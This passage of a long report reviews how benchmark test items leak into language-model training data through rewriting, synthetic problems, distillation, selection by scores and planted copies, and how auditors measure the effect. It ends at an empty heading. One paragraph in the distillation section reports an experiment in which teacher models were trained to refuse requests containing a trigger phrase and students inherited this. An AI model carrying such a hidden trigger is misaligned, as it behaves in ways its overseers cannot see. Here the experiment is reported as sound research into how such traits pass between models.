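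The most useful result comes from comparing models trained on different corpora. StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in that corpus and 33.8% of the rest. Easier problems could also explain that gap, but the 104 weren't easier for CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, where solutions to only two of them appeared. It solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. StarCoderBase's training data therefore probably did help. The comparison can't show whether the model copied particular solutions or had been trained on more examples of common functions like these. It also doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile were also in The Stack.

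StarCoderBase also failed some problems whose solutions appeared at least ten times in its training data. One such problem is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. Code that subtracts one is very common, but little of it appears with that problem, so a model could be trained on many examples of it without learning to connect the two.

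## Can a search find data that were made from a benchmark?

A search can find data made from a benchmark if the wording of the test items, or at least the underlying problems, is still in the corpus. But a benchmark can also influence training data through a model that has learned the test, or through a developer who chooses data by test scores. The corpus may then contain nothing that resembles a test item. The table shows what would happen to the baker problem under each route.

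| Route | Example | What remains in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model rewrites or translates a web page that contains the problem | The same problem in other words |
| New problems from old | A model writes variations on a similar problem in the benchmark's training set | Related problems with other answers |
| Contaminated teacher | A model that has memorised the problem writes training text about something else | Nothing recognisable |
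| Selection by score | A developer keeps the pages that most improve scores on such problems | Ordinary pages, in proportions that suit the test |

### Web pages rewritten by a model

Developers now use models to rewrite web pages on a very large scale, mainly because good web text is running short. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports over 2.5 trillion new tokens selected or generated from Common Crawl. Some come from pages that the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased, or translated into English from nine other languages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a rephrasing method that helped produce a 7-trillion-token training set for the model AFM4.5B. About 58% of the tokens in OLMo 3's mid-training mix come from sources that *Olmo 3* labels synthetic.

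An n-gram search can find copied test items if a developer filters the pages before rewriting them, because the items are still in their original words. *MultiSynt/MT* reports doing this only for an experiment, and the released corpus was not filtered this way. The experiment's filter flagged 34,969 English documents, about 0.02% of the 155 million originals (the paper prints 0.0002%). An auditor could repeat the check on the English pages and then use the corpus's identifiers to find the translations of any flagged pages.

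Filtering the source documents can't catch test text that the rewriting model adds from memory, so a developer also needs to check the output. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, did both for a collection of 686,000 synthetic textbooks. A search for shared 13-grams flagged about 0.07% of tokens in both the source documents and the finished books. They removed the flagged books and concluded that word-for-word leakage was unlikely to explain their model's gains. That conclusion is reasonable but doesn't cover paraphrases.

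OLMo 3's developers ran their n-gram filter after generation. It found whole validation and test sets in older collections such as Flan, which inserts benchmark items into fixed templates without changing their wording. But it missed nearly all the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a stronger check that used embeddings to compare the finished documents with four benchmarks.

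A low match rate after rewriting is therefore hard to interpret. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, present FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens that a small model produced by turning web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems with solutions. They searched for 10-grams shared with their test suite and flagged 841 documents per billion tokens in high-quality source pages, compared with 735 in the rephrased text. They take this as evidence that rephrasing doesn't amplify contamination. But this search can also miss test items that the model paraphrased, so the lower figure doesn't show that the rephrased text reveals the content of fewer items.

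The same audit flagged about 1,900 documents per billion tokens in REWIRE, an earlier collection that a much larger model rewrote from low-quality pages. REWIRE's source pages may have contained more test text, or the model may have added some. An auditor would have to compare each rewritten document with its source to find out.

### New problems from a benchmark's training set

Many benchmarks come with a training set, a separate group of items that developers may freely use. OLMo 3's TinyMATH data come from the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, and *Olmo 3* documents each step. A model wrote 100 similar problems for each original, about 750,000 in all. The developers then generated Python solutions (729,000 documents) and two kinds of conversational text discussing those solutions (another 1.42 million documents). Nearly all of the resulting 1.14 billion tokens went into mid-training.

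This process may have produced some MATH test items, even though none were used as input. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* showed that some MATH test problems already have a reworded counterpart in the training set. A hundred variations on each counterpart could easily include a few that are even closer to the test problem. A search by meaning could find these. OLMo 3's filter removes copies of a benchmark's training items as well as its test items, so it deletes the original 7,500 problems wherever it recognises them but keeps the variations.

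Some developers treat such variations as leakage. The judge model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* has a category for training problems that use the same method as a test item and differ from it only in surface details or numbers. It also rates each match from 0 (harmless) to 4 (must be removed), so developers don't have to delete every exercise that teaches a common method.

This route becomes much more serious if a developer confuses the training set with the test. Soofi S's developers built a dataset of paraphrased training items from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. After publishing their first report, they discovered that the dataset had contaminated their GPQA results. Their software had selected each benchmark's training portion by name, but a file named "train" can contain the items people normally use for testing. The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout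 this stage without noticing the problem, because the paraphrases were such a small share of the training data that the score rose slowly, as it would from real learning.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* illustrates why it helps to know where data came from. Once the developers knew which files contained the paraphrases, they didn't need to recognise each one. They now check each dataset against a list drawn from its original publication, and also screen the final mixture for shared n-grams. The list is the more useful safeguard, since an n-gram screen would probably miss paraphrases like the ones that caused the problem.

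### Text from a teacher that has learned the test

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, tested whether a student can pick up leaked answers this way. They first trained a teacher on the test items of GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. They then trained a student on a different dataset, such as 20,000 medical exam questions, using this measure of error:

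student's error = (1 − α) × L_hard + α × L_soft

L_hard is the student's error on the medical questions' correct answers. L_soft is the difference between the student's and the teacher's scores for each answer option. With α = 1, the student learns only from the teacher's scores. The researchers also repeated the experiment with MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, and with RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams, in place of the medical questions. The table gives percentages for BERT models with only two layers, which are tiny by current standards:

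| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no leak | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Teacher trained on the test | 95.5 | 99.6 |
| Student trained on medical questions | 73.9 | 62.3 |
| Student trained on RACE | 69.2 | 47.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, random guessing scores 25%, and OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 77.3%. A two-layer model can't work out graduate-level science, so the students' scores must come from the leak. But a search of their training questions would find only medical or reading exams. When the researchers replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the same string of the letter "a", the student still scored 50%. When each student became the teacher of the next, the fifth student scored 72.2%.

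The experiment was an extreme case, because the teachers had specialised in the test and the students had access to the teachers' numerical scores. Those scores carry much more information than text, and a text corpus doesn't contain them. The effect on larger models is also unclear. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored 39.4% on GPQA Diamond, but the comparison includes no Llama model trained without the leak.

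Most synthetic data in open corpora is text alone, which is closer to a follow-up experiment by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. Some of their students trained only on text from the teacher, either 3,000 sequences of numbers or 3,000 answers to general questions from a public collection called Dolly. For GPQA, the teacher had trained on the benchmark's main set, which includes the Diamond questions. For ARC-Challenge, it had trained only on the official training set. The table compares these teachers with a clean one, using a student with 0.6 billion parameters:

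| Student's training text | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, contaminated teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, teacher with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 26.3 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Number sequences | 28.3 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Answers to Dolly questions | 26.3 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The GPQA result is weak evidence that leaked answers can pass through text. The gap between the two teachers is three questions out of 198 with number sequences and ten with Dolly answers. Each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the researchers ran most settings only once. The ARC gaps of eight to nine points are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But that teacher was not trained on the test, so the student probably became better at this kind of question rather than learning the answers.

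Another part of the study suggests that individual answers don't pass easily from teacher to student through text. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger phrase. Students that learned from the teachers' word probabilities refused up to 85.5% of such requests, while students that learned only from text refused at most 5.5%. A memorised answer is similarly narrow, since it comes up only in response to one question.

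Mansurov and colleagues also tested only student models from the same family as their teacher, and they cite earlier work in which models passed on traits through number sequences only when they shared a base model. It's therefore uncertain how much a model such as OLMo 3 could inherit from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which wrote some of OLMo 3's reasoning examples. A search of OLMo 3's data could find a test item that GPT-4.1 had copied out, but it can't show whether GPT-4.1 had learned the test.

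### Data selected by test scores

The last route needs no model-written text. Developers usually rank web pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained on examples to recognise good pages. OLMo 3's classifier was trained partly on OpenHermes-2.5, the instruction collection that *Tracing the Roots* linked to a dataset containing TheoremQA questions.

Some of the effect of such a classifier is visible in the corpus. The developers of Gaperon hid 35 benchmark documents in a large set of web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifiers that picked better training data also tended to rank the benchmark documents higher. *Gaperon* notes that if a document with test items ranks in the top 5% and a developer keeps only that 5%, the document's share of the training text rises about 20-fold. Repeating the best pages, as OLMo 3's developers do, raises that share further,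 and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar scheme that uses an in-house classifier. A search can find these extra copies, but not the preference for other pages that only resemble test questions.

Developers also use test scores to decide how much of each kind of text to include. For OLMo 3, Ai2 trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a suite of tests. *Olmix* (2026), which describes the method, says the suite includes MATH problems. Ai2 then used a formula fitted to the results to find the mixture with the best predicted average, which contained much more science and software text than the web normally does. This method let the correct answers influence the corpus without adding them to it. The mixture consists of a few dozen proportions, so it can favour subjects that the tests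 cover but can't store the answers to thousands of questions.

Choosing whole datasets by score allows closer tailoring. Ai2 considered 25 sources of mathematical text in 80 short training runs and kept five. The table shows how many points four of these added to a partly trained model's scores:

| Dataset | How the developers made it | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraneMath | Rewrote mathematical web pages | 18.5 | 27.4 |
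| MegaMatt | Rewrote mathematical web pages | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| TinyMATH | Varied MATH training problems | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Dolmino Math, from OLMo 2 | Measured progress by GSM8K test scores | 10.4 | 38.2 |

The two sets of rewritten web pages raised GSM8K scores about one and a half times as much as MATH scores. TinyMATH, built from MATH, raised both about equally, while the set developed with GSM8K scores raised GSM8K scores nearly four times as much as MATH scores. The runs used different amounts of text, so the comparison is rough, but relative to the web pages, each of the other two datasets seems to favour the benchmark that guided it. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from the GSM8K training set itself, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists among the contents of Dolmino Math.

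Developers can check for this kind of tailoring by keeping some tests out of their decisions. OLMo 3's developers used a test called RULER to guide their work on long documents and saved another, HELMET, for the end. At 32,000 tokens, the smaller OLMo 3 model beats Apertus 8B by nearly ten points on RULER and trails it by a tenth of a point on HELMET. This is weak evidence of tailoring to RULER, because HELMET separates these models less. Llama 3.1 8B also leads Apertus by 22 points on RULER but by only about one on HELMET.

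### Records of how developers made the data

With a record of the source pages or seed problems, an auditor could search their original wording and then look up the text made from them. The prompts would show whether a developer had asked for imitations of a benchmark. If the auditor knew the name and version of the model that wrote the text, they could test whether that model can recite test items. To check how data were selected, an auditor would need the classifier's training examples, which can be searched, and a list of the tests that guided each decision.

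Recent releases vary in how much of this they provide:

- *Olmo 3* is among the most complete. It names the collections that trained its quality classifier, the models that wrote many of its new datasets and the tests used to choose them, and it links to prompts. One of these datasets, written by Qwen2.5 32B, follows rules inspired by the instructions that human writers received for reading-comprehension benchmarks. It mainly improved scores on three such benchmarks, DROP, SQuAD and CoQA.
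- Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase with its prompts and code, and both its source pages and the model that rewrote them are public.
- Tao and colleagues name their models and print their prompts, but the source documents come from a private corpus at Tencent, so outsiders can't search them.
- *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset of synthetic exercises, including questions in the style of MMLU. It names the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models that wrote them, but describes the starting material for the science and mathematics questions only as "high-quality math and science seeds".

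Even complete records usually lead back to a model whose training data are secret. Mansurov and colleagues therefore recommend using teacher models whose training data are known. OLMo 3's developers did this when they generated synthetic long-document exercises with OLMo 2, so an auditor can search the teacher's data too. But OLMo 2 was itself trained on mathematics problems written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, according to *OLMo-Detect*, and outsiders can't search those models' training data.

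## Does a match mean that the score is too high?

The quickest way to check whether leaked items raised a model's score is to compare its accuracy on matched and unmatched items. This comparison can overstate or understate the effect, because matched items may be easier or harder than the rest.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. A model that has seen none of them solves 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, for a score of 60%. The table shows two cases in which a corpus contains copies of 40 items. In the first, most of the copied items are easy, and the copies don't help the model. In the second, most are hard, and the copies raise accuracy on the copied hard items from 40% to 60%.

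| | Mostly easy items, no effect | Mostly hard items, real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matched items | 30 easy, 10 hard | 10 easy, 30 hard |
| Accuracy on matched items | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy on unmatched items | 53% | 67% |
| Score on the whole benchmark | 60% | 66% |
| Score without the copies | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the model does 17 points better on matched items even though the copies make no difference. In the second, the copies inflate the score by six points, but the model does slightly worse on matched items. The estimated performance gain would be about seven points in the first case and just below zero in the second.

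The results of Spiesberger and colleagues give some support to the first pattern, since easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in OLMo 3's data. Basic exercises probably appear in more courses and tutorials, although the judge model may also have detected duplicates of simple problems more easily.

Codeforces rates its problems by difficulty, so an auditor can compare matched and unmatched problems with similar ratings. Most benchmarks don't have ratings, but an auditor can use the results of a model trained on other data instead, as with CodeGen-NL and MBPP. An auditor can also test the model on altered versions of the items. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (*Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, 2024) warn that the altered versions may be easier than the originals, which could hide the drop in accuracy that would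 reveal a leak.

### What happens when an auditor removes leaked items

To measure the error in such comparisons, researchers need to know what the model would have scored without the leak. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same part of DCLM-baseline, but added items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and other benchmarks to one model's corpus. They randomly chose to insert each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the number of copies didn't depend on the item's difficulty.

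Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used one of these pairs to simulate leaks. The models had 8 billion parameters and had trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers drew many sets of 500 MMLU items, 30% of which had leaked, and tried to correct each score by removing items the model seemed to have memorised. They identified these from the probabilities the model assigned to the words, with a cut-off based on estimated performance gain. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, compared with the score of the model that never saw the leaked items:

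| Leaked items | Copies of each | Error without correction | Error after removing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

When easy items leaked, the original score was nearly right, because the model would have solved most of them anyway. Removing them made the test harder, so the new score was much too low. A corpus search would identify leaked items more reliably than word probabilities do, but removing those items would still change the difficulty of the test.

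A better correction keeps the leaked items and uses another model's results to estimate how the model would have done on them had they not leaked. The error fell to 2.0 points for medium items but was still 11.2 for easy items and 15.4 for hard ones. Wei, Li and colleagues recommend that developers plant some test items in their training data at known rates to learn what memorisation looks like in that model. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the method that gives less weight to memorised items, but predicting how the model would otherwise have answered took several hundred.

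### Copies, model size and training length

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in text from FineWeb-Edu. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. They first had to remove near-duplicates, because every benchmark they used contained some. Near-duplicates can also distort an ordinary audit, since a leaked question may help a model answer a similar one that is counted as clean.

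In one set of experiments, the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. That law is a 2022 estimate of how to divide computation between model size and training data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The paper's methods section lists the third dose as 36 copies, but its results section lists it as 32.

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
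|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Other experiments varied model size and training length separately. With 7 billion tokens of training data, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points for the smallest model and 20 points for the largest. Longer training reduced the gain. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

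The effect of a single copy is harder to measure. In preliminary experiments, one copy often changed the score by one or two points, which was within the margin of error. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that a single copy could raise the 774-million-parameter model's score by as much as 3 points.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also found that models memorised less when the same number of copies was spread through more text. In their models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy still raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a trivia test. By their figures, 100 billion tokens was about 4.4 times the Chinchilla amount for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.7 times for the 8-billion-parameter model, so neither had trained for as long, relative to its size, as the models in which Bordt and colleagues saw the effect disappear.

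The wording and format of the copies also mattered. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not learn to answer the originals. The large gains from reworded items described earlier came from much more concentrated training. For WinoGrande, the researchers planted some items as multiple-choice questions but tested the model by having it fill in the blank. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, so a match can even lower a score.

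### Copies of MATH and generated answers

In most of these tests, the model only has to choose between given answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a test in which the model has to write a solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, including its worked solutions.

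Including up to ten copies of the test set in the training text barely changed the share of problems the models solved. The share rose sharply at around 100 copies and was close to 100% with the most copies. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. To make up the same proportion of a 6-trillion-token corpus, the test set would have to appear about 87,000 times.

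A second measure, the models' loss on the reference solutions, changed with far fewer copies. Loss is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the correct tokens. The researchers fitted this formula to the results for each number of copies:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the computation used for training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited computation. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. With one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a single copy can lower the loss more than unlimited computation on clean data.

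The drop in loss shows that one copy affected the models, but the claim about unlimited computation is doubtful because it extrapolates from very small models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 36 for each correct token. Much larger models almost certainly do better than that on mathematical solutions they have not seen.

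Loss responds to smaller doses of contamination than recitation does, because loss falls whenever the probability of a correct token rises, while reciting a solution requires getting every token right. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right would recite a 100-token solution perfectly about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time.

This also makes recitation sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for those trained on ten or fewer. The largest model solved almost none of the problems once the researchers reworded them or changed their numbers. But it couldn't solve MATH problems without training on the copies either, so these results may not apply to models that are already good at mathematics.

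### When the model saw the item

The training order of the original OLMo and Pythia models is published, so an auditor can count the copies of a benchmark item and see how far apart they were and how much training followed. Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of later training by planting all the copies early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model. After one more Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, every number of copies they tested still raised accuracy. After five such amounts, even 144 copies no longer had a measurable effect.

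The effect faded completely only when the later text was new. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the effect levelled off above zero. Developers now often repeat their best data, though much less than this, so it isn't clear how much of the effect their models would retain.

Bordt and colleagues also ran the experiment on intermediate checkpoints of OLMo. They trained a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on four copies of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA, which raised its average accuracy by 17 points. After 25,000 more training steps, which they give as 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores were back to normal, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points too high. A 1-billion-parameter checkpoint forgot the items after about a sixth as many tokens, roughly in proportion to its size.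 An auditor who compared only the checkpoints just before and after a leak could therefore find a large increase that the finished model no longer has.

*Hubble* includes six 1-billion-parameter models that were given the planted text during only part of training. The model given it in the first quarter had forgotten it by the end, while the model given it in the last quarter retained more of it than one given the copies throughout training. Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly. Their comparison relied on chance differences in where the copies fell, so probably few questions had all their copies near the end. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the contamination and forgetting experiments in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, and again found that the effect grew with the number of copies and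 could fade with further training.

For models too expensive to retrain, Bordt and colleagues suggest a rough calculation based on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. The fraction of an early update that remains after later steps is:

remaining fraction = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each later step, which controls the size of the updates, and λ is the weight decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update would remain after 100,000 steps. In their experiments, models forgot the planted items faster than this formula predicts. According to their calculation, OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama. The method is only a guide, because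 early data also influence which updates the model makes later.

For OLMo 3, this means that a match in mid-training deserves more attention than one early in pretraining. The 7B model trained on about 6 trillion tokens in pretraining, around 43 times the Chinchilla amount, so the effect of an early copy had a long time to fade. The mid-training stage had only 100 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter. Even an item at the start of that stage was followed within it by less than the Chinchilla amount, which did not erase the effect of any of the doses in the small model.

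### Leaks that reappear after post-training

Test items in the training data may seem to no longer affect a base model's score, yet still raise it after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on 25 billion tokens of clean text, and another that also had five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models scored higher at first, but the gap was close to zero by the end of this training.

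The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test items. In nearly every comparison they report, the contaminated version now led by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was about 4 points. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked solutions, this advantage was limited to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated version also showed smaller gains on GSMPlus (an altered version of GSM8K) and HumanEval, which had not been in the planted data.

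The gaps are small compared with the noise. With 1,319 GSM8K questions, the difference between two models' scores can have a standard error of almost 2 percentage points, and the researchers' error bars don't account for variation between training runs. The same pattern across several models is stronger evidence than any one gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training set increased the loss on its test set for models trained on more than ten copies of that test set, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. This is consistent with the other study, which used only five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones. A contaminated model can forget part of a test during fine-tuning and still have an advantage over a clean one.

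When benchmark data leaks into post-training, the model has less chance to forget it, because little or no training follows. The ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, were in the data for OLMo 3 Instruct's final stage, so the order of the data gives no reason to expect that the model forgot them.

### Why researchers disagree about small leaks

Some researchers think small leaks usually do little harm. OpenAI reached that conclusion about GPT-4, and Bordt and colleagues argue that individual test items probably don't matter in many recent training runs because these use so much data. But Singh and colleagues conclude that developers have often underestimated the effect of contamination, and that even one occurrence of matching text can matter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimates that contamination may have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

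Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The largest models that Singh and colleagues studied, Llama 65B and Pythia 12B, had trained on about 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. In the planting experiments, a few copies had large effects in models trained at about that ratio. Singh and colleagues also found that larger models tended to benefit more from contamination. In both families, the larger models had trained on fewer tokens per parameter, so they had less time to forget as well as more capacity to memorise.

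The two groups also measured different things. Bordt and colleagues counted exact copies they had added themselves, whereas Singh and colleagues counted matches as short as eight tokens in natural data. Where there is a short match, the data may also contain many related passages that the search didn't count, and easier items may be more likely to have such matches. Either would make the effect of a match look larger than that of a single planted copy.

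The evidence that later training erases leaks comes from exact copies in pretraining, tested directly in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Auditors therefore have good reason to discount a few copies early in a long run, but much less reason to discount a leak near the end of training, or one in a base model that still has to go through post-training.

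## What do open corpora show about models with secret training data?

Open corpora can help an auditor study a closed model in two ways. The auditor can search a public source that the developer probably used, such as Common Crawl. They can also test detection methods on open models, checking the results against the training data, before relying on those methods for closed models.

### Common Crawl as a substitute

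Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the first Llama models, according to Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*. They used it to estimate contamination in models whose data they couldn't see. Searching the full text would have cost too much, so they took three steps:

1. They joined each question to its correct answer and searched for the result with Bing, limited to the years in which the developer probably gathered its data.
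2. They compared the pages with the query using METEOR, a measure of shared wording that tolerates small insertions and different word forms. An item counted as contaminated if its METEOR recall was above 0.75.
3. They looked up the matching page's address in Common Crawl's index. The addresses took up 2.5 terabytes, whereas the crawls add about 20 terabytes of data a month.

The Bing searches cost about $900. The table gives the results for October 2020 to October 2023:

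| Benchmark | Items found | Items found with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| CSQA | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1.1% | 1.1% |

People often share exam questions online, which probably explains the high rates for the first three. WinoGrande's makers had people write its items from scratch. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because a benchmark's rate can change greatly from one crawl to the next, as GSM8K's did in 2025.

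Li and colleagues checked their method against Meta's analysis of Llama 2. For the years 2017 to 2020, they found that 8.3% of HellaSwag was contaminated, while Meta had reported 8.4%. For MMLU, they found 8.7% and Meta had reported 11%. The HellaSwag figures agree only under Meta's stricter cut-off. Under a looser one, which counts every item that is at least 20% contaminated, Meta's figure is about 26%.

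### Why availability doesn't prove use

A test item in Common Crawl was available to every developer, but some developers may have filtered it out. Li and colleagues found signs of this in C-Eval scores. Yi 6B, a model trained on Chinese and English, scored 81% on the questions they had found with answers and 67% on the clean ones. Mistral 7B, which they class as an English model, scored 46% and 47%. Mistral's developer may have dropped most Chinese pages. Yi's higher score on the questions found with answers could also come partly from widely shared questions being easier.

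Developers can also block known sources of test items, but the list of web pages to exclude that MMLU's makers published would have stopped only 1.5% of the cases that Li and colleagues found. Blocking every domain on the list would have stopped 21%. The search could also be wrong about a page, because it checked only for the page's address in Common Crawl, and someone could have added the question after the crawler's visit.

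A search of Common Crawl can miss contamination too. It doesn't cover licensed archives, private databases, messages from users or most post-training data.

An auditor can strengthen the evidence by comparing a model's performance on test items with whether those items are available online. Ravaut and colleagues describe a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found, for programming problems from before the models' training cut-off, a link between a problem's presence on GitHub and the models' success on it. They also cite later work in which models did no worse on newer programming problems, so the absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

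### Membership inference

A membership inference test uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. The simplest version averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and flags any text that scores above a cut-off. But models also assign high probabilities to predictable text they have never seen, so researchers have tried several corrections. Zlib adjusts for how much a compression program can shrink the text. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%. A third method subtracts the score the text gets from a similar model that didn't train on it.

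Researchers usually measure a test's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Some early evaluations of membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, used old Wikipedia pages as training texts and pages from after 2023 as unseen ones. A method could therefore succeed by recognising newer topics. The Pile allowed a fairer comparison because it comes with held-out text from the same sources. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that one method's AUC on Pythia models ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random samples of the Pile, where 0.5 is chance. It concluded that methods such as Min-K% had been detecting differences in date. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar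 conclusion for models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It attributed the poor results to the size of the corpus, the small number of passes through it, and the fact that many unseen texts closely resemble training texts.

*OLMo-Detect* controlled for these differences more strictly by matching training texts and unseen texts from OLMo 2's sources on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. Without this matching, AUC rose in some cases and fell in others, by up to 0.42. For mathematical web pages, the simple probability test's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. An auditor who doesn't know how two sets of text differ therefore can't tell whether a result is too high or too low.

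GSM8K was an exception. The five best methods averaged an AUC of 0.87 on GSM8K problems for the 7B model and 0.97 for the 32B. OLMo 2 had trained on each problem about six times, but repetition alone doesn't explain the result, since web pages it had trained on nine times were much harder to detect.

### Detecting one document or a collection

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested these methods by repeating the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They randomly chose one document to add from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Ai2's released model served as the control without the added documents, because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the small share of text that those documents replaced.

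The table covers documents the model saw only once. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
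| Model trained on the original data in the same order | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the best comparison model, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the added documents at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of documents that had not been added. Detection improved with repetition, and the test caught 79% of papers added eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

An outsider studying a closed model usually has neither a similar model to compare it with nor matched texts known to be absent from its training data. The lack of unseen texts can be a serious problem because training on some documents also raises the probability of similar ones. Among the arXiv papers, those left out of training gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, and those added gained only 0.023 more. A test for exam questions could therefore mainly detect other exam questions in the training data.

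### The ordering test

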